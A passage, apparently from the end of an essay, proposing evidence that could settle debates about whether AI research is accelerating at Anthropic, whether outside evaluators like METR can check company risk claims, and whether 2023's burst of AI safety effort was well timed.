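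The first question is whether the acceleration at Anthropic continues. If METR repeats its study in late 2027 and finds a rate well above 2.8 times the old one, the top of its present confidence interval, then something probably began in late 2025, and 2023 came before it. If the rate has fallen back, 2025 and 2026 will look more like a fast period within a longer trend. A rate of 2.3 times the old one would fit the present estimate and do little to decide between these two readings.

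People could also agree in advance on what counts as crunch time, as rosehadshar wanted in 2023. Anthropic already has an early-warning threshold for automated research, but people still disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

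A threshold is of little use if the company that has to act on it also interprets the evidence and keeps most of it secret. Cotra suggested measurements that would be harder to dispute. Companies could publish their highest internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they release a model. They could also report what share of code changes AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. Anthropic's figure of 80 per cent covers only the writing, and the share of changes that no human has properly checked would be a better sign that AI is taking over the research. Cotra wanted sceptics to see such data too, since the public would be more likely to believe a warning from someone who had long dismissed the idea.

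To test the case for a steady pace, researchers would need to follow the people who worked on AI safety in 2023 and compare those who sprinted with those who didn't. The field may be too small for this. Researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap in departures as large as the one between Stanford physicians with and without burnout. The total of 340 is most of the field in early 2023. An easier first step would be to check whether people saved more changes to public code and documents on weekends and late at night in spring 2023. This would at least show whether many people sprinted.

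The claim that 2023 was the right moment depends on whether anyone needed the institutions that began then. Researchers could ask British officials which of the AI Security Institute's results they used in 2026 and what they would have done without those results. METR's usefulness is harder to judge from the outside, because METR is also a main source of evidence that the critical period has begun. Anthropic could say whether any organisation other than METR was qualified to look at its data, and whether it would have let one do so.

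For those who think the response was too small or badly aimed, the most telling evidence would be a training run that a company stopped or delayed because of what outsiders found. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model within a month of METR's report. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, but Anthropic hasn't published the records that would show whether the report did.
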